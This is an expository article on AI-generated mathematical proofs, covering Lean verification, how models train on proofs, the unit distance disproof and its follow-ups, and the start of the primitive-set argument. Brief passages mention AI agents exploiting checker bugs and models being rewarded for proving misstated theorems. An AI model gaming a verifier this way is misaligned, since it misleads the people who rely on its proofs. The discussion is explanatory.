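# Machine-generated mathematical solutions as a basis for human research and as training data for AI models

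## What are machine-generated solutions, and what could they be used for?

A machine-generated solution is a mathematical proof, counterexample or construction whose main idea came from an AI system, whoever wrote the final text. Most recent ones come from large language models, which learn from a large body of writing and produce text piece by piece. Some come from search programs, which try many candidates and keep the best. The most famous example concerns the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about a function whose zeros govern how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, worked on it with the company's Claude models and released a proof on 20 November 2026.

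Mathematicians can study a machine-generated solution, extract the idea that made it work, and use that idea to prove further theorems. AI developers can add the solution to the training data of later models to try to make them better at mathematics. Being correct doesn't guarantee that a solution will be useful in either way, because the proof may be unreadable, and a model may learn to repeat it without getting any better at solving other problems.

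In early December, djbinder (2026) wrote in *Quantifying the mathocalypse* that dozens of open problems had been solved in the previous few months, which he or she considers unprecedented in the history of science. These include problems that people solved with heavy AI assistance and problems that AI systems solved themselves. The largest single batch came from OpenAI, which released 722 papers on 372 open problems in October 2026, according to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026). The batch covers 90 of the 500 open problems that AI models rank highest in all of mathematics. Only 78 of the 372 results (21%) are counterexamples, so most are not isolated exceptions.

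### Four kinds of output

What a reader can check, and what a reader can hope to learn, depends on the form in which the answer arrives.

The most basic machine-generated solution is an explicit construction, which is a mathematical object, or a recipe for one, that shows something is possible or beats a known bound. *What Remains Human in Mathematics in the Age of AI* (Moradifam, 2026) describes how AlphaTensor, a DeepMind system from 2022, found recipes for multiplying small matrices that beat some of the best human-designed ones. Anyone can confirm such a recipe by doing the algebra, but it comes with no explanation of why it works.

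A system can also produce a program that generates constructions. FunSearch, another DeepMind system, wrote code that built a larger cap set in dimension eight than any previously known. (A cap set in dimension eight is a collection of strings of eight digits, each 0, 1 or 2, in which no three strings lie on a line.) Readers can study the code as well as the cap set, and the code may show a pattern that is hard to see in the list of strings.

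An informal proof is an argument in ordinary mathematical prose, which mathematicians check by reading. For example, OpenAI's May 2026 disproof of the unit distance conjecture described a family of point sets and argued in prose that they have the required property. A formal proof is written in a language such as Lean, so that a program can check every step. Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis is a formal proof of about 17 million lines.

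Results can be converted between these forms. In January 2026 two young enthusiasts, Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, used OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro to solve Problem 728 on a list of questions left by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*, Barreto then verified the argument with Aristotle, a tool from the startup Harmonic, and the software engineer Nat Sothanaphan had ChatGPT write up the formalised result in prose.

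Autoformalisation, the translation of prose into Lean by software, has become very fast. People took about 20 work-years to produce the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on packing spheres in three dimensions, as Hales (2026) notes in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*. In September 2026 Anthropic's agents formalised Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, and by November the company could do the same in 30 hours, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* column. The ideas in such a formalisation came from people, so it is not a machine-generated solution in the sense used here, but a developer can still train a model on this machine-written mathematics.

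### What Lean checks

A Lean file separates the statement of a theorem from its proof. Both use definitions, most of which come from Mathlib, a shared library of over 100,000 definitions and nearly 300,000 theorems. A small trusted program called the kernel checks the proof and accepts it only if every step follows logically from the definitions, axioms and earlier theorems. Acceptance means that the steps prove the formal statement, but human readers must judge whether that statement expresses what the mathematician had in mind.

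A formal statement can differ from the intended theorem in only a small detail. The formalisation expert Kevin Buzzard gives an example in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). According to Fermat's Last Theorem, no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is at least 3. A careless author might write in Lean that aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ for all natural numbers a, b, c and all n ≥ 3. This compiles in Lean, but the statement is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

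This particular slip does little harm, since no proof of a false statement will compile. A slip that makes the statement true but weaker than intended is worse, because the kernel will accept a valid proof of it. Some formal statements are also long enough that such a slip could go unnoticed. Axiom, an AI startup, formalised the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the building blocks of all finite groups. The definitions behind its statement take around 5,600 lines, and Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have carefully checked the ones for the sporadic groups. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's code proves it. That is reasonable, since an error in the list would probably have made the theorem false, but it gives less protection against a definition that is too loose.

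Sometimes the Lean code proves something other than the paper's main theorem. Buzzard estimates that, for around 38 of the 290 OpenAI results that came with Lean code, the code does not even state that theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is the paper's Corollary 5.4. OpenAI had never claimed otherwise, but a reader who saw only that the paper "comes with Lean" could easily think the code proves the conjecture.

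Buzzard asks four questions of any Lean proof, especially one that an AI system wrote. Does the formal statement match the informal one? Does the code compile? Does it prove that statement and no other? And is the proof valid, or does it exploit a bug in the kernel? The last question became more pressing in 2026. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a short spike in bugs that people found in Lean's kernel and other checkers with the help of AI models, though Breitner had not seen an AI agent exploit one unless someone asked it to. The usual defence is to run the same proof through several independently written checkers.

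A proof of the Riemann hypothesis passed all four tests within a day, according to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The statement of the hypothesis was already in Mathlib, where experts had vetted it. Dozens of people compiled the code, two separate tools confirmed that it proves exactly Mathlib's statement, and several checkers accepted the proof. Two of those checkers have been formally proved, relative to set theory, never to accept a false proof.

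So the theorem is as certain as anything in mathematics, but hardly anyone can yet explain why it is true. Alpöge published no readable paper, and written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, according to Torres (2026) in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*. Mathematicians want a digested proof, which people have checked, simplified and rewritten to make its idea clear. Rubinstein offers the beginnings of one in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, a 265-page working draft dated 22 November and written with the help of three AI systems. The draft deduces the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis from one main inequality and two further estimates, then reduces the inequality to thirteen numbered hypotheses, none of which it proves outright.

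### How a language model learns

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Given some text, it returns a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). To write, a program picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. All training adjusts the weights in small steps to make some continuations more probable and others less so.

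Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most text, including web pages, books, papers and computer code. At each position in the text, the training program adjusts the weights to make the token that actually came next more likely. In symbols, it lowers the average of −log p(next token | text so far). This objective doesn't directly depend on whether the text is true, so a flawed proof affects the weights about as much as a sound one of the same length. A machine-generated proof posted online can therefore enter the pretraining data of later models, whether or not it is correct, unless the developer filters it out.

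In fine-tuning, the developer continues training the model on a much smaller set of examples, chosen because they show the desired behaviour, such as hard problems with good solutions. The arithmetic can stay the same; the difference is in the choice of examples. The developer can deliberately include machine-generated solutions that a checker has approved. In expert iteration, the model produces solutions, a checker filters them, the developer trains the model on those that pass, and the cycle repeats.

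Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards needs no worked solutions, only problems and an automatic check, which may compare a final number with the known answer or run a formal proof through Lean. Suppose the model makes eight attempts at a problem and two pass. In one common scheme, each pass earns a reward of 1 and each failure 0, and the program subtracts the group's average, here 0.25. The two correct attempts then score +0.75 and become more probable, while the six others score −0.25 and become less probable. If all eight fail, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem, so the method struggles to get started on problems that are far too hard for the model. Flaws in the check also affect training, since a model that proves a misstated theorem still receives the reward.

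Pretraining and fine-tuning use the text of a published solution. Reinforcement learning does not need that text, but it can use the problem and, if there is one, the formal statement.

### What "building on a result" can mean

When mathematicians say that a new paper builds on an old one, they may mean that it cites the old theorem, improves the numbers in it, or applies its method to another problem. These three uses require very different amounts of understanding.

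A mathematician who wants to cite a theorem only needs to know that it is true, and a Lean certificate is enough for that. For example, the October release includes a proof that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8. The Riemann hypothesis says that every nontrivial zero has real part exactly 1/2. Leech and colleagues found four other papers in the release that cite the 7/8 result, and they point to one follow-up outside it. An author who needs only the bound can use it without reading the 199-page proof. When Alpöge's proof gave a stronger bound six weeks later, the same author could switch to that bound without reading any of the proof's 17 million lines.

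To improve a bound, someone usually has to study the proof and find where it loses precision. Erdős had conjectured that n points in the plane have at most n^(1+o(1)) pairs at distance exactly 1, where the exponent approaches 1 as n grows. OpenAI's model found point sets with at least n^(1+ε) such pairs for some fixed ε > 0. Quanta Magazine reports that human mathematicians substantially improved this bound within weeks.

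Applying a method to another problem is the most demanding use, because the idea has to work outside the setting in which it arose. Later in 2026 four mathematicians used techniques related to those in the unit distance proof to disprove a version of another Erdős conjecture, on sums and products of real numbers, though there is some room for argument about how much they owed to the machine. Human methods also appear in machine-generated solutions. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer describes a favourite trick of his, which replaces a geometric space with an object from ergodic theory, the study of long-run averages. He found it, along with two papers that rely on it, in OpenAI's solutions of two problems that he thought could hardly be further apart.

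People who call machine proofs valuable for research mostly have this last kind of reuse in mind. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) has no doubt that mathematicians who understood the ideas in all 372 results could do "all sorts of new things" with them. This benefit depends largely on understanding the ideas. Wouter van Doorn, who solves Erdős problems in his spare time, described to Quanta Magazine what that involves: he takes an idea from a language model, tries to understand it, then simplifies and generalises it. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, sees many papers of 100 to 200 pages that no human has read or is going to read.

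### Recall and transfer

A similar distinction applies to models. Suppose a developer trains a model on the unit distance proof. Reproducing that proof on request shows recall, while getting better at problems whose solutions were not in the training data shows transfer. For example, the model might apply the same number-theoretic tools to a different question in geometry. Recall is useful, but only transfer would make machine-generated proofs a source of new mathematical ability. A user can also paste the proof into the model's input for it to work from, which is called in-context reuse. This does not change the model's weights, so the benefit lasts only while the proof is in the input.

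It can be hard to tell from outside whether a model has worked out a proof or reproduced one from its training data. On Christmas morning 2025, before their success with Problem 728, Barreto and Price announced an AI solution to Erdős Problem 333 as the first that a language model had found entirely on its own. A few hours later, another user of Bloom's site pointed out that Erdős had resolved the problem in a 1977 paper. The model may have absorbed that paper in training or worked out the argument afresh, and the proof alone is not enough to tell which. In January 2026, a team led by Google DeepMind ran its Gemini model on 700 Erdős conjectures listed as open on Bloom's site. It solved four and found old, forgotten solutions to nine more.

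A developer who controls the training data can do better by testing the model on problems deliberately kept out of that data. Close variants have to stay out too, since a model that has seen a proof for one set of numbers may need very little skill to adapt it to another. Researchers call it contamination when a solution has slipped into the training data or the model can look it up during the test, because a correct answer is then no longer evidence of ability.

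## How did an AI counterexample lead mathematicians to new theorems?

The unit distance problem, which Erdős raised in 1946, asks how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly 1 apart. Points spaced one unit apart on a line give n − 1 such pairs, and a square grid with unit spacing gives about 2n. Erdős found that a suitably rescaled grid gives more, with n^(1+c/log log n) pairs for some constant c > 0. This exponent approaches 1 as n grows, though very slowly. He also used the fact that two circles of radius 1 meet in at most two points to prove that the number of pairs is at most a constant times n^(3/2). Spencer, Szemerédi and Trotter lowered the exponent 3/2 to 4/3 in 1984, and nobody has lowered it since.

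Erdős believed the grid was essentially the best arrangement. The strong form of his conjecture puts the maximum at n^(1+C/log log n) for some constant C. The weak form, n^(1+o(1)), requires only that the exponent approach 1. As Alon, Bloom and colleagues recount in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026), by 1995 he was offering $500 for a proof or disproof of the weak form.

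On 20 May 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved both forms by finding sets of n points, for arbitrarily large n, with at least n^(1+ε) unit distances for a fixed ε > 0. The company was testing the general-purpose model on a collection of Erdős problems. OpenAI asked it to resolve the question without hinting at the answer, and printed the prompt with the proof.

### The grid as Gaussian integers

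The new construction generalises Erdős's grid. To see why the grid works, we can write each grid point (a, b) as the complex number a + bi, which is called a Gaussian integer when a and b are whole numbers. Two Gaussian integers are √m apart when their difference c + di satisfies c² + d² = m. For m = 5 there are 8 such differences, for m = 5·13 = 65 there are 16, and for m = 5·13·17 = 1105 there are 32.

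Each new prime that leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4 doubles the count, because it splits into two factors in the Gaussian integers and the difference between two points can contain either one. For example, 5 = (2 + i)(2 − i). With t such primes, nearly every point of a large grid has 2^(t+2) others at distance √m, and shrinking the grid by a factor of √m makes these distances 1.

The grid has to be at least about √m wide, so n must be at least about m, which is a product of t different primes. That product grows roughly like t^t, so t can be at most about log n / log log n, and the t doublings give a factor of about n^(log 2/log log n). Erdős needed a larger prime for each further doubling, and each prime added more points to the grid than the one before.

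### Fields of growing degree

A number field consists of the rational numbers, a root of a polynomial, and every number that arithmetic can produce from them. Its degree is the number of rational coordinates needed to specify an element. The Gaussian integers, for example, belong to a field of degree 2. The model's idea was to keep the primes fixed and let the degree grow. In the digested proof by Alon and colleagues, this works as follows.

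Let K be a field of degree 2f formed by adding i to a field of real numbers whose defining polynomial has only real roots. K can be placed inside the complex numbers in f essentially different ways, so each element of K has f complex coordinates. The integers of K form a lattice, a regular array of points, in a space of f complex dimensions. In fields of this type, an element with absolute value 1 in one coordinate has absolute value 1 in all of them.

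Let U be the set of lattice points with absolute value 1 in every coordinate, and let W be the set of lattice points whose coordinates all have absolute value at most R. If x lies well inside W and u lies in U, then x + u is also in W, and x and x + u are exactly 1 apart in each coordinate. Keeping only one coordinate of each point in W gives a set of points in the plane. No two lattice points share the same value in that coordinate, so each such pair becomes a distinct pair of points at unit distance.

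This gives a fixed gain in the exponent because the number of points and the number of partners both grow exponentially in f. Suppose W has n points, where n is at most B^f, and a point has on average at least b^f partners at unit distance, where b > 1. Then the average number of partners is at least n^(log b/log B). If b and B stay fixed as f tends to infinity, the exponent stays fixed too.

The remaining step is to find enough elements of absolute value 1. For example, dividing the Gaussian integer 2 + i by its mirror image 2 − i gives (3 + 4i)/5, which has absolute value 1. In a larger field, factorisation into primes can fail for numbers, so mathematicians work with ideals, for which it always holds. Only some ideals correspond to a single number. However, the ideals fall into h classes, where h is the field's class number, and the ratio of two ideals in the same class always corresponds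 to a number.

The proof uses a prime p that splits completely in K, which means that p breaks into f pairs of mirror-image prime ideals. Each pair contributes its first ideal a times and its second k − a times, where a is an integer from 0 to k that can differ between pairs. This gives (k + 1)^f different products. By the pigeonhole principle, at least (k + 1)^f / h of them share a class. Dividing the products in that class by one fixed product among them gives ratios that each correspond to a number α, and α divided by its mirror image has absolute value 1. So U has at least (k + 1)^f / h elements. Their denominators divide p^(2k), so they all lie in a finer copy of the same lattice.

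This could still fail if the class number grew faster than exponentially in f. The class number is at most the discriminant of the field, a number that also measures how thinly the lattice fills its space. So the proof requires infinitely many fields of increasing degree whose discriminants grow at most exponentially with the degree.

Golod and Shafarevich showed in the 1960s how to build such a family, called an infinite class field tower. They proved that a certain kind of symmetry group must be infinite if it has d generators and at most d²/4 relations between them, and when the group is infinite, the tower never stops. Alon and colleagues allow only the primes 3, 5, 7, 11, 13 and 17 to contribute to the discriminant of the real fields and require 101 to split completely. Their group has 5 generators and at most 6 relations, which is below 5²/4 = 6.25, so the tower is infinite. Adding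 i to the fields gives a discriminant of at most r^(2f), where r = 2·3·5·7·11·13·17 = 510,510. U therefore has at least ((k + 1)/r²)^f elements. Since k does not depend on the choice of fields, it can be made large enough for the argument to work.

### Why experts had missed it

Number theorists already had all the main ingredients for the counterexample. Ellenberg and Venkatesh had used a similar pigeonhole argument to study class groups, and Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna had built towers in which infinitely many primes split, although the model's paper did not properly credit this history. In the reflections that Alon and colleagues attach to their proof, Thomas Bloom writes that to find the counterexample, a good mathematician would have had to spend significant time on the problem, seriously try to disprove the conjecture, believe that other number fields were worth exploring, and know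 enough class field theory to see that existing theorems provide the towers.

Will Sawin explains why the third condition was harder to meet than it looks. The natural way to generalise the grid, replacing the Gaussian integers with the integers of another fixed field and taking larger and larger regions, gives exactly Erdős's bound again. This is because in any fixed field, the number of useful primes up to a given size and the size of their product follow the same law as in the Gaussian integers. Smaller corrections go in both directions and favour no field over another. Someone who tried a field of degree 4, then one of degree 6, would have seen no improvement and no reason to continue.

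At a colleague's suggestion, Jacob Tsimerman had looked for a counterexample using a varying family of fields of bounded degree. He also thought of letting the degree grow, but he calls that "a very scary dynamic" which often doesn't work out. W. T. Gowers had thought about the problem a little and never considered that the conjecture might be false.

The model spent most of its reasoning trying to build a counterexample, according to Arul Shankar, and at one point it wrote, "Number fields deserve a closer look." The public can read only a summary, OpenAI's *Rewritten Chain of Thought for the Solution to the Unit Distance Problem*, which is limited evidence of how the search went. Still, Bloom's explanation that the obstacle was deciding to look there at all fits the other accounts. Gowers guesses that an expert would have needed only a few hints, and Melanie Matchett Wood believes that the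 same group of experts would have found a counterexample if someone had assembled them to search for one.

### What people changed

The model's original argument was correct but more complicated than the one above. It used each prime ideal only once (k = 1) and needed many ordinary primes to split at the same time. With ℓ primes contributing to the discriminant, about ℓ² primes can split while the tower stays infinite, and 2^(ℓ²) eventually exceeds any power of the discriminant bound. After reading this argument, Sawin noticed that a single split prime is enough if its factors are raised to high powers.

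The model had also built its towers from extensions whose degrees are powers of 3. Victor Wang suggested using powers of 2 instead, which are slightly simpler to write down. Possible "nuisances" with 2-towers appear in the model's reasoning, but none turned out to matter. The digested proof is only a few pages long and assumes one or two graduate courses in algebraic number theory. Wang thinks a somewhat longer argument would have been harder to verify, because people might have been less willing to spend time on the details.

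The digested proof also gives an explicit exponent of about 1 + 6.24 × 10⁻³⁸. The gain over 1 is so small partly because Alon and colleagues took the smallest k that works. Doubling k in their formula gives a gain of about 2.5 × 10⁻²⁰, 17 orders of magnitude larger, with no drawback. They wanted to show that the gain is positive and did not try to optimise it.

Sawin (2026), in *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem*, attempted this and reached 1.014114 by improving nearly every step. The AI proof required its primes to split completely, and the smallest primes that do so tend to be very large. Sawin allows them to split only partway, so he can use 2, 3, 5 and 7, which give far more unit distances for the number of points they require. He also replaces the class number with a smaller quantity, the relative class number, and uses a sharper bound for it. His final choice has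 13 primes in the discriminant and 22 primes that split far enough. The condition for an infinite tower is then 36 ≤ 12²/4, which holds with equality.

Others improved Sawin's exponent within a day. In *Improving the lower bound for the unit distance problem*, nor (2026) used GPT-5.5 Pro to search for better parameters and reached 1.03172 on 21 May. The online table *Erdős unit distance exponent* lists several similar entries from that week. Better parameters alone raised the exponent to about 1.0319, and changes to the proof then raised it to 1.03583. Naslund, working partly with ChatGPT, obtained this last value, which the table still marked as unverified in June. In *Optimizing Explicit Unit-Distance Lower-Bound Certificates*, Emmerich (2026) uses randomised optimisation to improve on Sawin's parameters while keeping the same 13 primes.

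Sawin proved that his version of the method cannot give an exponent above about 1.243, even if every class number involved were as small as possible. It therefore cannot reach the upper bound of 4/3, and closing the gap will take a different construction, a better upper bound or both.

Each of these exponents has the form 1 + ε, and the extra factor n^ε reaches 2 when n = 2^(1/ε).

| Result | ε | n at which n^ε = 2 |
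|---|---|---|
| Digested proof, Alon and colleagues | 6.24 × 10⁻³⁸ | a number with about 4.8 × 10³⁶ digits |
| First optimised bound, Sawin | 0.014114 | about 2.1 × 10²¹ |
| Naslund's bound, listed in *Erdős unit distance exponent* | 0.03583 | about 250 million |
| Ceiling of the method, Sawin | 0.24295 | about 17 |
| Upper bound of 1984 | 0.33333 | 8 |

The new point sets do not beat the grid at these sizes, because the grid's factor of roughly n^(log 2/log log n) is much larger than theirs for all ordinary n. Their factor overtakes the grid's only when the natural logarithm of n reaches the number in the last column. For Naslund's exponent, n would then have about 110 million digits. The counterexample settles what happens in the limit, but Erdős's grid is still the better choice for any set of points that anyone could draw.

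### The sum-product conjecture

The unit distance result soon led to the disproof of a second conjecture, which has no obvious connection to distances. For a finite set A of numbers, let A + A be the set of all sums of two elements and AA the set of all products. If A = {1, 2, …, 10}, there are only 19 sums but 42 products. If A consists of the ten powers of 2 from 1 to 512, there are 19 products but 55 sums, which is the most possible. Erdős conjectured in the 1970s that no set can have both few sums and few products. More exactly, the larger of A + A and AA should always have at least |A|^(2−o(1)) elements, where |A| is the size of A.

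*The sum-product conjecture is false for real numbers* (Bloom, Sawin and colleagues, 2026) constructs arbitrarily large sets A of real numbers whose sumset and product set both have at most |A|^(2−c) elements, for a fixed c > 0. Bloom had explained the construction on his website by 31 May, eleven days after OpenAI's announcement, in the post *Sum-product, unit distances, and number fields* (Bloom, 2026). He and Sawin had both worked on the digested version of the unit distance proof.

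Their starting point is an older example by Balog and Wooley. It uses the set A = GP of all products of an element of G with an element of P, where G is a geometric progression such as 1, 2, 4, …, 2^k and P is an interval of whole numbers. G has few distinct products and P has few distinct sums, so A has some of each property. But powers of 2 spread out so fast that the sum set of A is still large, and the example beats the trivial bound |A|² only by a logarithmic factor.

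In a number field of high degree, G can be much denser. Let K be a field of degree d that can be placed inside the real numbers in d ways, so that each element has d real coordinates. Let P be the set of integers of K whose coordinates are all close to some large number X. The units of K are the integers of K whose reciprocals are also integers of K. The only units in the ordinary integers are 1 and −1, but K has infinitely many when d is at least 2, and their logarithms form a lattice of dimension d − 1. Let G be the set of units whose coordinates all have size between e^(−Y) and e^Y. Up to constants, G has Y^(d−1) elements.

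The sum set stays small because multiplying by an element of G stretches each coordinate by at most e^Y, so all the sums lie in a box with sides of about X·e^Y. Counting the integers of K in that box shows that A + A has at most (C·e^Y)^d |A| elements, where C is a constant. If X is very large compared with e^Y, this is only slightly more than |A|.

Each element of the product set AA is a product of two units and two elements of P. Multiplying two units adds their logarithms, so the products of units fill a box only twice as wide, and there are at most C^d |G| of them. There are at most |P|² products of two elements of P. Since A has |G||P| elements, AA has at most C^d |G||P|² = C^d |A|²/|G| elements. Once Y is large enough, |G| is at least (2C)^d, so AA has at most |A|²/2^d elements. Because |A| grows only exponentially in d, the factor 2^d is a fixed power of |A|, a reduction that the one-dimensional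 example could not provide.

All of this needs fields of arbitrarily high degree whose discriminants grow only exponentially with the degree, and Martinet had constructed suitable ones by 1978. Bloom and colleagues estimate that c can be at least 0.00000087. Because the degree of the field has to grow like log |A|, the result does not cover sets of whole numbers, which were Erdős's main interest.

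They say the OpenAI counterexample inspired them to revisit disproving the conjecture with number fields of large degree. They used GPT-5.5 Pro as a sounding board early on, but describe the final proof, including all its main ideas, as almost entirely human-generated. The exception is one lemma that GPT-5.5 Pro suggested. By this lemma, a unit u whose coordinates all have size between 0.618 and 1.618 must be 1 or −1. They need this to show that different pairs from G and P give different elements of A. The lemma's proof takes three lines. If u is neither 1 nor −1, then u² + 1/u² − 2 is an integer of K whose coordinates all lie strictly between 0 and 1. The product of these coordinates then also lies strictly between 0 and 1, which is impossible because it must be a whole number.

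A post on the blog Computational Complexity (2026) accepts this account, on the grounds that people whose proof came from AI would boast about it. The history of the proof is better evidence. An earlier version used small split primes, as the unit distance proof does, but the authors were surprised to find that they could drop these primes. Their main construction also doesn't use the pigeonhole argument for elements of absolute value 1. They took from the machine's proof the decision to let the degree grow while the discriminant stays under control. This was enough to lead experts back to an idea they had already considered, but they still had to devise the set A themselves.

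The same construction gave them several more theorems. One disproves a stronger conjecture about sums and products of k elements at a time. Another shows that a known upper bound on the number of solutions of x₁ + … + x_k = 1, with every xᵢ in a group generated by d numbers, has the best possible dependence on d. They also found counterexamples in finite fields. In certain fields of power series built on a finite field, the effect is far stronger than for real numbers. In one case, the set of sums and the set of products both have size below |A|^1.906.

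### Where the idea stops

The obvious next target was the distinct distances problem, which asks how few different distances n points can have. Guth and Katz had already shown that there are at least about n/log n, within a factor of √(log n) of what a grid achieves, so only a small improvement was possible. In Alon and colleagues' paper, Sawin explains why even that is hard to achieve with the new method. Each useful prime ideal multiplies the count by at least 2 in the unit distance problem, but a prime ideal of size q helps only by a factor of 1 + 1/q in the distinct distances problem. If every prime below 100 helped, the combined factor would be about 5 for each dimension, and using all the primes below a million would raise it only to about 15. Making so many primes useful increases the discriminant much faster than the combined factor, and the resulting loss exceeds the gain.

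A similar difficulty arises for unit distances in three-dimensional space. A cubic grid already gives somewhat more than n^(4/3) pairs there, and a number field could improve on this only through another product of factors close to 1. Some of those factors are below 1, which makes an improvement even harder. Sawin presents both as serious obstacles to the natural approach, but he does not prove that number fields can never help.

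Bloom gives "a moderated yes" to the question of whether the counterexample improved anyone's understanding of discrete geometry. The counterexample showed that number theory matters more to such geometric questions than people had suspected. But it introduced no new geometric tools, which a proof of the conjecture would probably have required.

### Tao's digestion and the later papers

The mathematician Terence Tao worked through the constructions himself in July. His *A digestion of unit distance constructions* (What's new, 2026) describes them all by two numbers, the number of primes t and the degree D of the field. If the primes all have size about T, then, ignoring technical losses, the construction has about T^(Dt/2) points, and each point has about 2^(Dt/2) partners. The gain in the exponent is therefore log 2/log T, which depends only on the size of the primes. Erdős fixed the degree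 and used more and more primes, so T had to grow and the gain shrank. The gain stayed constant in the construction by OpenAI's model because it kept the primes fixed and increased the degree.

This view leaves room for an intermediate construction. Anthropic's Mythos model helped to find one in which both numbers grow. It uses the field generated by i and the square roots of many ordinary primes, which is far more elementary than a class field tower. The gain in the exponent, c/log log log n, still tends to 0, so the construction disproves only the strong form of the conjecture. Alpöge also has a one-page disproof of the strong form, which *The uniform-constant Erdős unit-distance conjecture is false* formalises in Lean. Tao can easily imagine a history in which someone found the intermediate construction first and then refined it into OpenAI's. If he is right, OpenAI's model skipped a step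 that people could have taken on their own.

Tao borrowed some of his vocabulary from a follow-up result. In *Split primes and the Elekes-Rónyai problem*, Pohoata (2026) calls adding more primes horizontal amplification and raising the degree vertical amplification. The problem is how many values a polynomial f(x, y) takes when x and y each run over n numbers. The polynomial x + y can take as few as 2n − 1 values. Elekes had conjectured that polynomials without such a special additive or multiplicative form always take nearly n² values. Pohoata shows that x + y + (x − y)² is a counterexample. His proof starts from a small irregularity in remainders modulo a prime and amplifies it both horizontally and vertically.

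By August OpenAI had listed five follow-up papers in a footnote to *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*: the sum-product paper, Pohoata's paper and three others. Lee, Pohoata and Zhu study repeated distances in the kind of lattice that the counterexample uses. Goh and Hatami consider how much information two parties must exchange to decide whether a point lies on a line. Saha, Xu and Ye show that finding the two points furthest apart in a large set takes roughly quadratic time when the dimension can grow, under a standard assumption about the difficulty of logic problems. The last two papers are in theoretical computer science and address problems very different from Erdős's question. OpenAI benefits from a long list, and the footnote does not explain how much each paper draws on the model's proof.

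In a July paper, mathematicians built on the AI counterexample, and an AI model then contributed to their proof. *The sharp exponent for the minimal distance problem* (2026) is about n points in a square, each with a line through it, and how far every point can stay from the lines of all the others. The plan was to use the number fields from the unit distance work to find a better-behaved version of an older construction by Ruzsa, of sets in which no two elements differ by a perfect square. The acknowledgements credit the decisive step entirely to GPT-5.6 Pro, which suggested replacing the Ruzsa-like set with the lattice of trace-zero elements (those whose coordinates add up to 0). This improved the exponent from 4/5 to the best possible value, 2/3.

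## Can an AI proof supply a method that works on other problems?

In April 2026 an AI model proved a conjecture about primitive sets, which are sets of whole numbers greater than 1 in which no number divides another. The primes form a primitive set, and so do the numbers from 51 to 100. The proof contained a technique that settled several related questions with only small changes, whereas mathematicians had to rebuild the idea from the unit distance counterexample for each new problem.

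Erdős measured a primitive set A by the sum f(A) of 1/(a ln a) over its members a. He proved in 1935 that f(A) stays below a fixed bound for every primitive set, and later conjectured that the primes give the largest value, about 1.6366. Lichtman proved the conjecture in *A proof of the Erdős primitive set conjecture* (2022).

Problem 1196, which Erdős posed with Sárközy and Szemerédi in 1966, is the conjecture that if every member of a primitive set A is at least x, then f(A) is at most 1 + o(1), where the o(1) term tends to 0 as x grows. No constant below 1 would work, because the numbers with exactly k prime factors, counted with repetition, form a primitive set whose smallest member is 2^k and whose sum tends to 1 as k grows. Lichtman had the best earlier bound, e^γ·π/4 ≈ 1.399, where γ ≈ 0.577 is Euler's constant.

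### From one prompt to a readable proof

Liam Price, who is 23 and has no advanced training in mathematics, had earlier worked on Problem 728 with Kevin Barreto. Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem* reports that he gave Problem 1196 to GPT-5.4 Pro one Monday afternoon without knowing the problem's history, and that the model solved it from a single prompt. The model took about 80 minutes to find the proof and another 30 to write it up as a paper, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro reportedly solves a longstanding open Erdős math problem*. Price sent the result to Barreto, who alerted experts.

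Lichtman told Scientific American that the raw output was "quite poor" and that it took an expert to work out what it meant. He and Terence Tao shortened the proof to bring out its main idea. Much of this work took place in the public comments on Bloom's *Erdős Problem #1196*. One commenter complained that the proof dwelt on routine steps and did not stress the original ones. The published summary of the model's reasoning did not help, because it omits the von Mangoldt function, on which the whole argument depends.

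Price, Barreto, Lichtman, Tao and four others released a general version of the method three weeks after Price's prompt, in *Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains* (Alexeev, Barreto and colleagues, 2026).

### A random path through the divisors

The von Mangoldt function Λ(q) equals log p when q is a prime p or a higher power of p, and 0 otherwise. Adding up Λ(q) over all the divisors q of n gives log n, which restates the fact that n factors uniquely into primes. The numbers Λ(q)/log n therefore add up to 1 and can serve as probabilities. The von Mangoldt chain is a random sequence that moves from n to n/q with probability Λ(q)/log n, and repeats this until it reaches 1.

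Take n = 12. The divisors with a nonzero Λ are 2, 4 and 3, with Λ(2) = Λ(4) = log 2 ≈ 0.693 and Λ(3) = log 3 ≈ 1.099. Dividing by log 12 ≈ 2.485 gives the first step:

| q | Next number, 12/q | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 0.279 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.279 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.442 |

From 6 the chain goes to 3 or 2, and from 4 it goes to 2 or 1 with equal probability. Over all possible paths, it passes through 4 with probability 0.442 and through 3 with probability 0.387. The set {3, 4} is primitive, and these probabilities add up to 0.829.

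No member of a primitive set divides another. Each number in the chain divides all the earlier ones, so a path can meet the set at most once. The probabilities of meeting its different members therefore add up to at most 1.

To bound f(A), we place mass on many starting numbers and let it flow down such paths, so that the total mass passing through each n is 1/(n log n). Each bit of mass passes through at most one element of A, so f(A) is at most the total mass we placed.

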